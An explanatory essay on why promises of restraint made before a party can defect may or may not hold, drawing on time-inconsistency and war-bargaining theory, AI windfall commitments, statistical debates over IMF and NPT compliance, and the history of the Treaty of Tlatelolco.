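# Committing to restraint before the incentive to defect arrives

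## What is an early commitment, and why might its timing matter?

An early commitment is a promise of restraint that a party makes before it can do what it renounces. For example, a state with no nuclear programme may join a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from its region. The founders of a company with no revenue may write a charter that caps the total amount investors can take out. A firm may promise to stop training AI models if one reaches a dangerous ability that none of its models has yet.

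Such promises are easy to make because the party gives up only what it cannot yet do. Parties will often agree about a hypothetical advantage that they would fight over if it were real. But the promise starts to matter only later, when the party can break it and would gain by doing so, and agreeing easily at the start does not guarantee that the party will keep it then. Economists and scholars of war have studied both what makes agreement easy and whether promises hold, mostly without early commitments in mind, and their results fit together fairly well.

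### Three dates and a test of survival

Three dates matter in such cases: when the party makes the promise, when it acquires the capability to break it, and when it first has an incentive to defect. Capability here means the practical ability to do the renounced thing within a short time. The incentive to defect is whatever the party would gain by breaking its promise, before counting any penalty.

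A commitment to restraint is tested only once a country has both the ability to break it and a strong reason to do so. Suppose a country signs a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons in 1970, finishes a plant that could make bomb material in 1988, and sees a hostile neighbour test a bomb in 1999. Its compliance before 1988 is no evidence that the treaty restrained it, because it could not have built a bomb. Between 1988 and 1999 it could have built one but had little reason to, so the real test of the treaty begins in 1999. If the neighbour had tested its bomb in 1975, the country would have wanted a weapon for thirteen years before it could build one, and the real test would have begun in 1988.

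A promise survives if the party could break it, had reason to, and did not. This excludes signatories that never became capable of breaking it, and capable ones that never had a motive. A promise also fails to survive if the party lawfully withdraws from it, or rewrites it, and then does what it had promised not to do. Survival can only be judged up to a particular date, since a promise that has held for twenty years can still fail later.

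The phrase "before any penalty is counted" matters because, if we subtracted the penalty first, a promise with a severe enough penalty would never face temptation. The strongest promises would then be the only ones that could not pass the test.

These dates are hard to determine in practice. A country may have latent capability, meaning it has the main ingredients of a weapon or system but has not built it, and observers can disagree for years about what counts as a "short time." Temptation is even harder to date because much of the evidence is in leaders' thoughts and the minutes of their meetings. Even when a commitment clearly survives, it may not be the reason the parties held back, since those that signed may be the ones that never intended to do what it prohibits (a selection effect).

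### Why a sincere promise can fail

People can break promises without being weak or acting in bad faith, because a plan that was best when they made it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. This problem is called time inconsistency. The modern form of the idea comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* traces their 2004 Nobel prize in economics to the research that paper started.

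Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. A government can announce that it will never build levees, and people would stay away if they believed it. But they can predict that the government will want to protect any houses that exist, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Everyone acts sensibly at each step, yet the result is worse than if nobody had built there.

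The algebra locates the trouble exactly. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in those periods, and let S be the social value of the whole. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, so x₁ is a function X₁ of both policies; x₂ is a function X₂ of both policies and of x₁. The best plan satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

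A government that waits until the second period to choose the best policy it can takes x₁ as settled. It therefore leaves out everything from ∂X₁/∂π₂ onwards, where ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of its second-period choice on what people did earlier because they foresaw that choice. The two answers agree only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to S.

Patents work the same way. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, and a government free to choose case by case would do so. Inventors would come to expect this and have less reason to invent. Almost nobody proposes such a policy. People instead debate how long a patent should last, which amounts to choosing a rule in advance and sticking to it. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules in general, and they insist that the reason is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil". They want the rules to be simple,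 so that any departure is obvious, and slow to change. They suggest, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years.

Early commitments follow the same pattern as the flood plain case. The benefits of promising (trust, trade, investors, a rival's forbearance) tend to come first, because others act on what they expect. The promise has to be kept later, after those others have acted. *Precommitments*, an online essay on binding one's future self, illustrates this with a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is expert at reading faces finds you dying of thirst in the desert and offers you a lift to the city if you promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. He will take you if you are someone who keeps promises, but if you always do whatever serves you best at the moment, he will see that you'll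 have no reason to pay once you are safe, and leave you there.

One reader of the essay objected that no special power of commitment is needed, since anybody who values honesty at $1,001 would pay. That seems right. Honesty is then part of the exit cost, which is everything a party loses by breaking or leaving a commitment, including penalties, lost benefits and lost reputation. States and companies rarely meet an expert face-reader, and outsiders cannot easily inspect their honesty, so outsiders look for exit costs they can see. *Precommitments* quotes Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and threats, making this point about contracts: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise".

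### When keeping quiet makes you stronger

The government in the flood plain gains no power when the houses go up. But many early commitments concern things that would change the balance of power, such as weapons or very capable AI. The difficulty is worse in those cases because, by the time a party has to keep its promise, others can do much less to make it do so.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state sometimes can't make a promise others will believe. State A, which is growing stronger, would gladly promise to keep its future demands modest, because that would stop its neighbour B from attacking while B still has the advantage. But no authority can enforce the promise, and once A is stronger it will do best by demanding as much as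 B would concede rather than fight. B can foresee this. The most A can do is give B everything in dispute today, and if B's expected decline is steep enough compared with the harm war would do to it, even that won't stop B from attacking.

The argument holds even if each state understands the other's motives perfectly and neither is bent on conquest. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might well have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered the Austrian empire. But Fearon writes that such a deal would be "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

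Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict and gave a general condition for it: bargaining fails when power shifts, within one period, by more than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. In a simple version, war destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake and the rising side's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now whenever

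Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning. A rival whose chance is rising from 50% to 70% can still avoid war by making concessions, but not if its chance is rising to 80%, whatever it says about its intentions.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell reports a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that itself confers military strength. The states never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, but they may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes them sharply. By the same reasoning, a capability that arrives in small steps should leave room to adjust a promise along the way, while one that arrives in a jump may not.

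Making a promise early is not enough to make it credible. Fearon's rising state makes a sincere promise while it is still weak, but nobody can rely on it.

The argument also applies to AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could convince its adversaries that, if it got very powerful AI well before they did, it would not use it to threaten their survival. One obstacle is the "power shift" problem, in which penalties that seem heavy today may seem light later. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a forfeit that would hurt now could become trivial, and a country that no longer needs other countries need not care what they think of it. The other is the "type shift" problem, in which intentions themselves change, because new people take office and because the people already there may want different things once dominance is within reach. This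 second problem is a reason not to promise early, since a longer gap between the promise and the temptation makes it more likely that someone else will be making the decision. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where adversaries are unsure that such dominance is possible at all, since modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

### The argument for signing before anyone knows who will win

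There is nevertheless a strong reason to commit early, which is that nobody yet knows who will hold power after the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the phrase "veil of ignorance" to this real and temporary ignorance. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know what place in society they would occupy. The United States and China could in principle agree now that whichever of them develops such AI first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might sign because it values a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources more than a 20% chance of having all of it.

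On average the two options give the same share, so the argument works only if the first slice of power is worth more than the last. This is plausible for most states, whose first concern is survival. If, for illustration, the value of a share rises with its square root and holding everything is worth 1, then a certain 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if the total will be enormous, a smaller fraction of it may be more than a party could have hoped to win by competing.

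By the same arithmetic, the opportunity for an agreement can pass. A country that comes to believe it has a 60% chance of winning values the gamble at 0.6 and will turn down a guaranteed 20%. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about power within a country: nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but as it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, the likely winners will work to keep and enlarge their advantage.

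*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI firms promise to donate part of any profits so large that only an economic transformation through AI could produce them. A firm would owe nothing until its profits passed 0.1% of gross world product. The rate would then rise in steps, up to half of any profits above 10% of gross world product. In the paper's example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion for that year. With a 1% chance of such success and a discount rate of 10%, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 is about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

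Committing early also has a legal advantage. American courts judge a corporate decision by how it looked when managers made it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise with such a low expected cost should pass, though a gift of the same size might look excessive once the profits were real. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable at the time and later brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model of competing developers in which firms likewise give up little expected revenue by joining, because the windfall is unlikely. In that model, the clause also spreads risk between the winner and the losers, which can make the race less dangerous.

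All of this explains why parties would sign, but not why the winner would pay. At signing, a firm faces a 1% chance of having to pay, discounted over four decades. If it wins, in 2060 it would owe $488 billion that year and again the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the winner has no incentive left to share once the race is over, and that making such commitments credible "is very challenging", though they think AI itself might help. O'Keefe and colleagues say careful drafting would close some loopholes, but concede that the clause alone probably could not deal with a firm set on flouting it.

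### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a party is deciding whether to sign a promise of restraint. Signing brings it a net benefit of 4, in trade or goodwill, which it keeps whatever happens afterwards. Later it will become able to do what the promise forbids, and doing so will gain it either 2 or 10. It will take the gain if it never signed, but if it did sign, it will break the promise only when the gain exceeds the exit cost.

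Say the large gain has a 40% chance. Staying out is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. A weak promise, with an exit cost of 4, is worth the benefit of 4 plus a 40% chance of a profit of 6 from breaking it, or 6.4 in total. The party therefore signs, and breaks its word if the gain turns out to be 10. A strong promise, with an exit cost of 12, is never worth breaking, so it is worth only the benefit of 4. The party refuses it because staying out is worth more.

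If the party decides earlier, when the large gain seems only 10% likely, staying out is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The strong promise is still worth 4, so this time the party will sign it. If the gain of 10 arrives, the party keeps its word, because it would lose 12 by leaving.

| Chance of the large gain | No promise | Weak promise (exit cost 4) | Strong promise (exit cost 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
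| 40% | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4 |

The party will accept the strong promise only while it thinks the large gain is less than 25% likely. Above that, someone would have to offer it a larger benefit to sign. At 40%, the benefit would have to exceed 5.2, whereas earlier anything above 2.8 would have been enough. The whole advantage of committing early is that a smaller benefit can secure a binding promise.

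But the weak promise is worth more than the strong one in every row. A party that can get the full benefit from a weak promise will choose it, however early it commits. To get a strong promise, others have to insist on one or give less in return for a weak one. At 10% the difference is only 0.6, so slightly reducing the benefits of the weak promise is enough to make the party choose the strong one. At 40% the difference is 2.4, and the party would still rather stay out than sign the strong promise.

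An easily given signature also reveals little about the party behind it. Every party in the table signs the weak promise, including the one that will break it, and so would a party with nothing to gain from defecting. Patell and Guest reach a stronger version of this result in a formal model where refusing to promise brings a preventive attack. An aggressive state then has good reason to sign and decide later whether to comply, so in the basic model there is no promise that only a restrained state would make. Paying a large sum up front does not help, because the state loses the money whether or not it later complies. A penalty that falls only on a breach does restrain the aggressive state, provided it is at least as large as the gain from defecting, but it does not reveal which states are aggressive.

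In the invented case, a party that signs a strong promise late shows that it expects little temptation, because only such parties will accept one by then. These are also the parties that least needed to be bound. A strong promise signed early, by contrast, can bind a party that later turns out to be strongly tempted.

The exit cost must still outweigh the gain from defecting when the temptation arrives, however, which may be decades after the commitment was made. Suppose the exit cost falls from 12 to 8 by the time a gain of 10 appears, because the party has grown rich or no longer needs its partners. The party then comes out 2 ahead by breaking its promise. *Precommitments* recalls how Odysseus avoided this problem by having his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. Because he couldn't free himself, he didn't need to guess how tempting their song would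 be. Courts and constitutions are less secure constraints because people have to run them.

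## How can we tell whether a promise restrained anyone?

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign. That alone is weak evidence that treaties restrain them, because countries can choose to sign the ones they would have obeyed anyway.

In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that countries seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, countries usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to comply, or social or economic conditions have changed in ways it can't control. They therefore favored technical help, better ways of settling disputes and more openness, and thought punishment did little good.

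Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that the record of compliance was good but rejected the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who suspects that orchestra rehearsals are a waste of money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn almost nothing about the value of rehearsals from counting mistakes.

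For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is what Downs and his co-authors call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two trading countries, each would charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation would last forever, no cut deeper than about 37% will hold, because deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the benefit of the treaty. So if governments are unwilling to punish one another, they will sign only mild treaties, and compliance will be high with hardly any enforcement.

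Much Cold War arms control fits this description. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and the second allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Governments cheated far more on the much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Japan, for example, built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced.

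The argument is weaker for the treaties that ended the Cold War, one of which cut strategic warheads by about 40% without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that those cuts may not be as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons had collapsed. They may be right, but nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can always guess that it would have done much the same.

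This measure works badly for early commitments. Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating depth from the state of affairs at signing, or from the trend before it. By either standard, a country with no nuclear programme gives up nothing when it renounces the bomb, so the treaty counts as shallow. If the country later learns to enrich uranium and acquires a dangerous enemy, the same treaty requires it to give up a great deal. We should therefore judge the depth of an early commitment when the temptation to break it arises, which may be decades after signing.

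### How a useless treaty can look effective

In a hypothetical world of 200 countries, 100 have signed a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons and 100 have not. Four of the signatories want a weapon, compared with 30 of the non-signatories. In each group, half of the countries that want a weapon build one, so 2% of signatories and 15% of non-signatories end up with the bomb. The treaty has stopped nobody, yet staying outside it seems to make a country more than seven times as likely to build a weapon.

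A treaty that works could produce the same figures. In every row of the table below, 30 of the 100 non-signatories want a weapon and 15 build one.

| | Signatories that want a weapon | Would build one without the treaty | Held back by the treaty | Signatories that build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless treaty | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Effective treaty | 30 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Effective treaty, signed mostly by suspects | 60 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

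The number of countries that built weapons does not, alone, distinguish the first row from the second. In the last row, powerful states have pressed the countries they most distrust into signing. As a result, signatories and non-signatories build weapons at the same rate, and the treaty appears to have had no effect even though it held back fifteen countries.

Researchers usually respond by comparing signatories with non-signatories in similar circumstances. In the example of the useless treaty, suppose that 10 signatories and 50 non-signatories have a nuclear-armed rival, and that every country that wants a weapon is among these 60. Among them, 2 signatories build a weapon (20%), as do 15 non-signatories (30%). The comparison reduces the gap from sevenfold to one and a half times, but there should be no gap, because the treaty has no effect. A gap remains because, among countries in equal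 danger, the ones less keen on a bomb were more likely to sign, and the researcher has no measure of keenness.

### The dispute over currency commitments

Political scientists have debated this problem most thoroughly for currency controls, which offer far more data than nuclear weapons. Under Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a member can promise not to restrict the payments its residents make for ordinary international transactions. It can never formally withdraw the promise, but it can break it, and has good reason to when it is short of foreign currency. A government can impose restrictions on the day it signs, so these are not early commitments. But governments are often tempted to break the promise, and the records cover 133 countries between 1967 and 1997.

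Signatories had payments restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%, according to figures in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005). Simmons (2000), in *Commitment and Compliance in International Monetary Affairs*, had already tried to remove the part of this raw gap that economic conditions explain. She adjusted for swings in trade prices, growth, reserves, the balance of payments, IMF loans and the time since a country last had restrictions. With these factors equal, a country had an 87% chance of restricting payments if it had not signed and 69% if it had, a difference of 18 percentage points. The effect peaked at 27 points two years after a country's last restrictions and had vanished by the sixth year. Simmons analysed separately what leads countries to sign, but she noted that her estimate of the treaty's effect did not correct for countries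 choosing whether to sign. This was partly because the economic variables very likely captured the reasons for that choice.

Von Stein doubted that signing restrained countries. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and by then they were behaving much as signatories did. IMF practice helps explain this, because officials generally urged a member to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. On this evidence, signing seems mainly to have confirmed changes that countries had already made.

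Her correction tries to account for motives that nobody measured. Give each country a propensity to sign, z, and a propensity to restrict payments, y. In simplified form,

z = measured causes of signing + μ

y = measured causes of restricting + ε

A country signs if z is above zero and restricts payments if y is above zero. The terms μ and ε capture influences on these decisions that are not in the data. Suppose a new finance minister firmly believes in open markets. That belief raises μ, making the country more likely to sign, and lowers ε, making it less likely to restrict payments. In an ordinary regression, the effect of the minister's belief on restrictions then appears to be an effect of the treaty.

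Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories. She assumed that the hidden terms follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, which let her estimate the correlation between them. Among signatories it was −0.53. Once she accounted for this correlation, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because qualifying takes enough effort to keep out those that would break the promise.

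Simmons replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005). She and Hopkins agreed that signing is not random but argued that a treaty can screen governments and still restrain them. A government may sign because it expects to comply, run into trouble it didn't foresee, and then try harder to keep its word because its reputation is at stake. They also suggested that governments might lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, much as students work before an exam. The treaty would then be partly responsible for the improvement before signature. Von Stein had anticipated this suggestion. She argued that governments building a reputation would be unlikely to let their conduct slip after signing, yet countries were less likely to have restrictions in the year of signature than in later years.

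The reply's statistical objections were more serious. One variable in von Stein's first equation predicted signing almost perfectly, so her method could not produce reliable estimates. Simmons and Hopkins then reran her model with the hidden correlations set to zero, which removes the correction for selection and changes nothing else. The estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points without the correction and 9.8 with it. Selection therefore accounted for about four points, and most of the difference between the two papers' results came from more routine modeling choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions.

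Their own method was to match countries, in the years around their first signature, with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and similar economies. To capture political will, they also checked that the pairs were alike in their openness to foreign capital and their membership of the world trade system. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43. That is close to Simmons's original peak, but the interval also includes von Stein's estimate of 13 points.

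Matching has the same weakness as the invented example, since it can only balance what researchers have measured. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from research on American elections. A political scientist had used matching to estimate that telephone calls raised turnout by five percentage points. The experimenters whose data he had used then applied his technique to people nobody had called, comparing those on the call list with those who were not. The technique estimated that being on the list lowered turnout by 5.6 points.

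Braumoeller and colleagues reanalyzed the IMF data using a model that, like von Stein's, allows for hidden motives but makes weaker assumptions about their distribution. They found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points on average among countries that had signed, and that the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade. They estimated that signing would have reduced the chance by 10.5 points among countries that had not signed, and they take this as a sign of screening, because those countries would have had to change more. So both sides were partly right. The commitment seems to have restrained governments somewhat, for longer than Simmons thought but much less strongly. A single figure for a treaty's effect deserves caution, since this estimate changed so much while the underlying records stayed nearly the same.

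A more relevant test for early commitments is whether they still restrain a government whose preferences have changed. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) examines countries whose executive had moved from right to left. Article VIII restrained these governments less, but it still had a significant effect. This is mildly encouraging, because the people who have to keep an early promise are often not the ones who made it.

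### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most of the world's countries have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection of nuclear material to detect its diversion to weapons. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has managed to produce a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That record is impressive, but we would also expect it if the countries that wanted weapons had stayed out of the treaty.

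Statistical studies have not settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restrained its members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces a list of 13 studies. Six found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The question is hard to settle partly because weapons programmes are secret and few countries have completed one. Results can change if a researcher redates one programme or adds another.

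Members joined for different reasons, a deeper problem that better records would not solve. Some never wanted a bomb and welcomed the help with civilian nuclear technology that came with membership. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In others, new leaders regretted their predecessors' signature but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. All of these appear in a dataset as members without a bomb, and a government that wants one has good reason to hide it.

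Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most advanced attempt to get round this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then used that estimate and other characteristics to match members with very similar non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. They also found that members were less likely to acquire weapons.

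A nearly sixfold gap is hard to dismiss. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their result. But they acknowledge that they cannot fully measure how much a government wants the bomb, and an unmeasured influence could account for much of the gap without reversing it. Averages of this kind are also limited as evidence about early commitments, because they include years in which a member lacked either the ability to build a weapon or a strong reason to. Excluding those years would leave too few for much statistical work.

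Early commitments may be easier to study than late ones in one respect, because a government can't base its decision to sign on a temptation it doesn't foresee. If a country renounces nuclear weapons while its neighbour is friendly, and a coup turns the neighbour hostile twenty years later, the coup partly approximates a randomised experiment. Researchers could compare signatories with non-signatories that had similar shocks, but the comparison would be imperfect because lasting traits affect who signs. Von Stein found that countries that eventually accepted Article VIII already differed from those that never did many years before signing. A country that signs early because it distrusts its generals, for example, may still be cautious about nuclear weapons for the same reason decades later.

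### What case studies can add

Historians can sometimes learn what officials wanted, which is missing from the datasets. The hypothetical country in the previous section could already make bomb material when a hostile neighbour tested a weapon in 1999. Suppose the minutes of a cabinet meeting from that year are now public. The defence minister asks for a bomb, and the head of the atomic agency says it would take eighteen months. The foreign minister replies that inspectors would notice within weeks and that foreign suppliers would then cut off fuel for the country's reactors, and the cabinet drops the idea.

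Those minutes would be better evidence than another hundred signatories that stayed unarmed. They would show that the government wanted to defect, had a practical plan, and gave up because of the consequences of breaking the commitment. If the finance minister had killed the plan because the country couldn't afford it, or an ally had offered protection, the treaty would deserve little credit. Real cases will often have mixed causes. An ally may offer protection partly to keep a country in the treaty, and a bomb programme may be unaffordable partly because the country has to hide it from inspectors.

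The value of officials' writings as evidence depends on when and for whom they wrote. A president who has decided against a weapon for lack of money may well tell the public that the country honours its treaties. Private advice written before the decision is more trustworthy, especially from someone who wanted the bomb and complained that the treaty stood in the way. Von Stein adds that qualitative researchers should ask why a country signed and examine its conduct from well before it signed as well as afterwards. If its leaders had already given up on the bomb and signed to advertise that decision, their later compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

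Statistics can help historians choose cases. Simmons and Hopkins recommend that people who know the countries closely study the pairs that matching produces, to find out why one government signed and the other did not. This also guards against choosing only famous crises, which may be unusual. But a case study can show that a commitment restrained one government without showing how often such commitments work.

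A treaty can also restrain a country without leaving any evidence in its archives. If officials take it for granted that the treaty rules out a weapon, they may never ask for it, and the archives would then look the same as those of a country that never wanted the weapon.

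## Did regional nuclear treaties bind states that later became capable?

In February 1967 fourteen Latin American countries signed a treaty at Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City, to keep nuclear weapons out of their region for good. Seven more signed before the end of the year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had shown them how easily another country's weapons could make their region a target. None of them could build a bomb, and most did not want one.

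Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, had nuclear ambitions, and during the 1980s both learned to enrich uranium, a process that makes reactor fuel and, if taken further, bomb material. They could have provided a real test of the treaty, but it did not bind either of them until 1994.

### A promise with a delayed start

Article 1 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967) obliges members to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They may not test, make, acquire or store nuclear weapons, or let anyone else do so on their territory. Each member must also negotiate safeguards with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the original text, a member that suspected another of violating the treaty could demand a special inspection, usually at its own expense. A member can leave on three months' notice if it judges its "supreme interests" are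 at stake.

Ratifying the treaty was not enough to bring these duties into force. Under the original Article 28, which became Article 29 after amendments in 1992, the treaty would take effect only once four conditions were met:

- Every eligible country in the region had ratified it.
- Every outside power with territory in the zone had ratified a protocol extending the ban to that territory.
- Every nuclear power had ratified a second protocol, promising to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.
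- The necessary safeguards agreements with the IAEA were in place.

A country that did not want to wait could waive any or all of these conditions. Mexico waived them when it ratified in 1967, and El Salvador did the same on 22 April 1968. From that day the treaty bound both countries. By April 1969 eleven countries had waived the conditions, enough to set up the treaty's agency, OPANAL. The dates below come from OPANAL's *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995).

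| | Signed | Ratified | Waived the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 14 February 1967 | 20 September 1967 | 20 September 1967 |
| Brazil | 9 May 1967 | 29 January 1968 | 30 May 1994 |
| Chile | 14 February 1967 | 9 October 1974 | 18 January 1994 |
| Argentina | 27 September 1967 | 18 January 1994 | 18 January 1994 |

Brazil was the second country to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but the treaty did not bind it for the next 26 years. Under international law, a country that has ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. But that duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed, and it did not subject Brazil to inspections.

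Brazil had no control over most of the conditions that had to be met before the treaty bound it. The Soviet Union did not ratify the second protocol until 1979, and France did not ratify the first until 1992. Cuba signed the treaty only in 1995 and ratified it in 2002. If Brazil had never used the waiver, it could have stayed unbound for 34 years after ratifying.

In *El Tratado de Tlatelolco*, a history written thirty years after the signing, Serrano argues that the delay was deliberate. Brazil had proposed a nuclear-free zone in 1962 but lost its enthusiasm after the army seized power in 1964, because the new rulers regarded nuclear energy as central to economic development. In the negotiations, Brazil led a group of countries that used the problems of Cuba's participation and the nuclear powers' guarantees to slow the talks and avoid a rigid treaty. Mexico and its allies wanted a quick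 agreement and got one by accepting Brazil's draft.

The conditions were defensible, since a cautious government might reasonably refuse to bind itself while a neighbour remained free to host Soviet missiles. The waiver was also cleverly drafted, because it let willing countries go ahead without the reluctant ones. But under it, the countries with the least to give up bound themselves first, while the two with the most to give up stayed out. This sorting was much like what von Stein described for currency commitments.

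The nuclear powers' promise not to attack covers only "Contracting Parties", which Article 2 defines as countries for which the treaty is in force. By staying out, Argentina and Brazil therefore had no right to that protection, and no vote in OPANAL. Other countries were thus already giving less in return for a weaker promise, as the worked example in the first section recommends. The difference was evidently too small to change either government's mind, perhaps because neither much feared a nuclear attack.

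Even countries that waived the conditions could get out unusually quickly. A member could withdraw its waiver on the same grounds as it could leave the treaty, but the withdrawal took effect the day it gave notice. On a plain reading, while any of the four conditions remained unmet, a country could free itself within a day instead of three months, though no member ever did so.

### "Peaceful" nuclear explosions

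In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep that option. Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco lets members carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". They must give advance notice, state the expected force of the blast and admit observers. They must also comply with Article 1, which bans nuclear weapons, and Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy uncontrollably and has characteristics suited to war.

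Any device able to excavate a harbour could also destroy a city. If every such device counts as a weapon, Article 18 permits no explosions until someone invents a nuclear explosive that cannot be used as a weapon. The United States took this view when it ratified the second protocol in 1971, saying that the technologies for peaceful and military explosives were "indistinguishable". Argentina and Brazil claimed that Article 18 gave them the right to carry out their own explosions. Serrano explains that the negotiators left the matter open because the two countries would not otherwise have joined, and that they relied on future technology to separate peaceful tests from military ones, which it never did. In 1974 India, which had joined neither this treaty nor the NPT, exploded what it called a peaceful device and showed that it could make a bomb.

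This ambiguity may have been a worse flaw than the delayed start. Argentina and Brazil read the treaty as allowing a member to build and test a working nuclear explosive, with observers present. Inspectors who can measure plutonium still can't verify that a government intends to use a device only for digging. So even if Brazil had waived the conditions in 1968, the treaty might not have stopped it from building a nuclear explosive.

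In practice, safeguards closed most of the gap. OPANAL reported in 1995 that every comprehensive safeguards agreement negotiated under the treaty prohibited the use of nuclear material in any explosive device, whatever its purpose. Argentina and Brazil later renounced the right to peaceful nuclear explosions.

### Did the treaty fail when it was needed?

The Treaty of Tlatelolco can be called a failure because it placed no binding limit on Argentina or Brazil in the 1980s, when both could enrich uranium and Brazil's armed forces were running their own nuclear programme. The two governments accepted the treaty only after they had given up their military nuclear ambitions and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material, so it mostly confirmed a decision they had already made.

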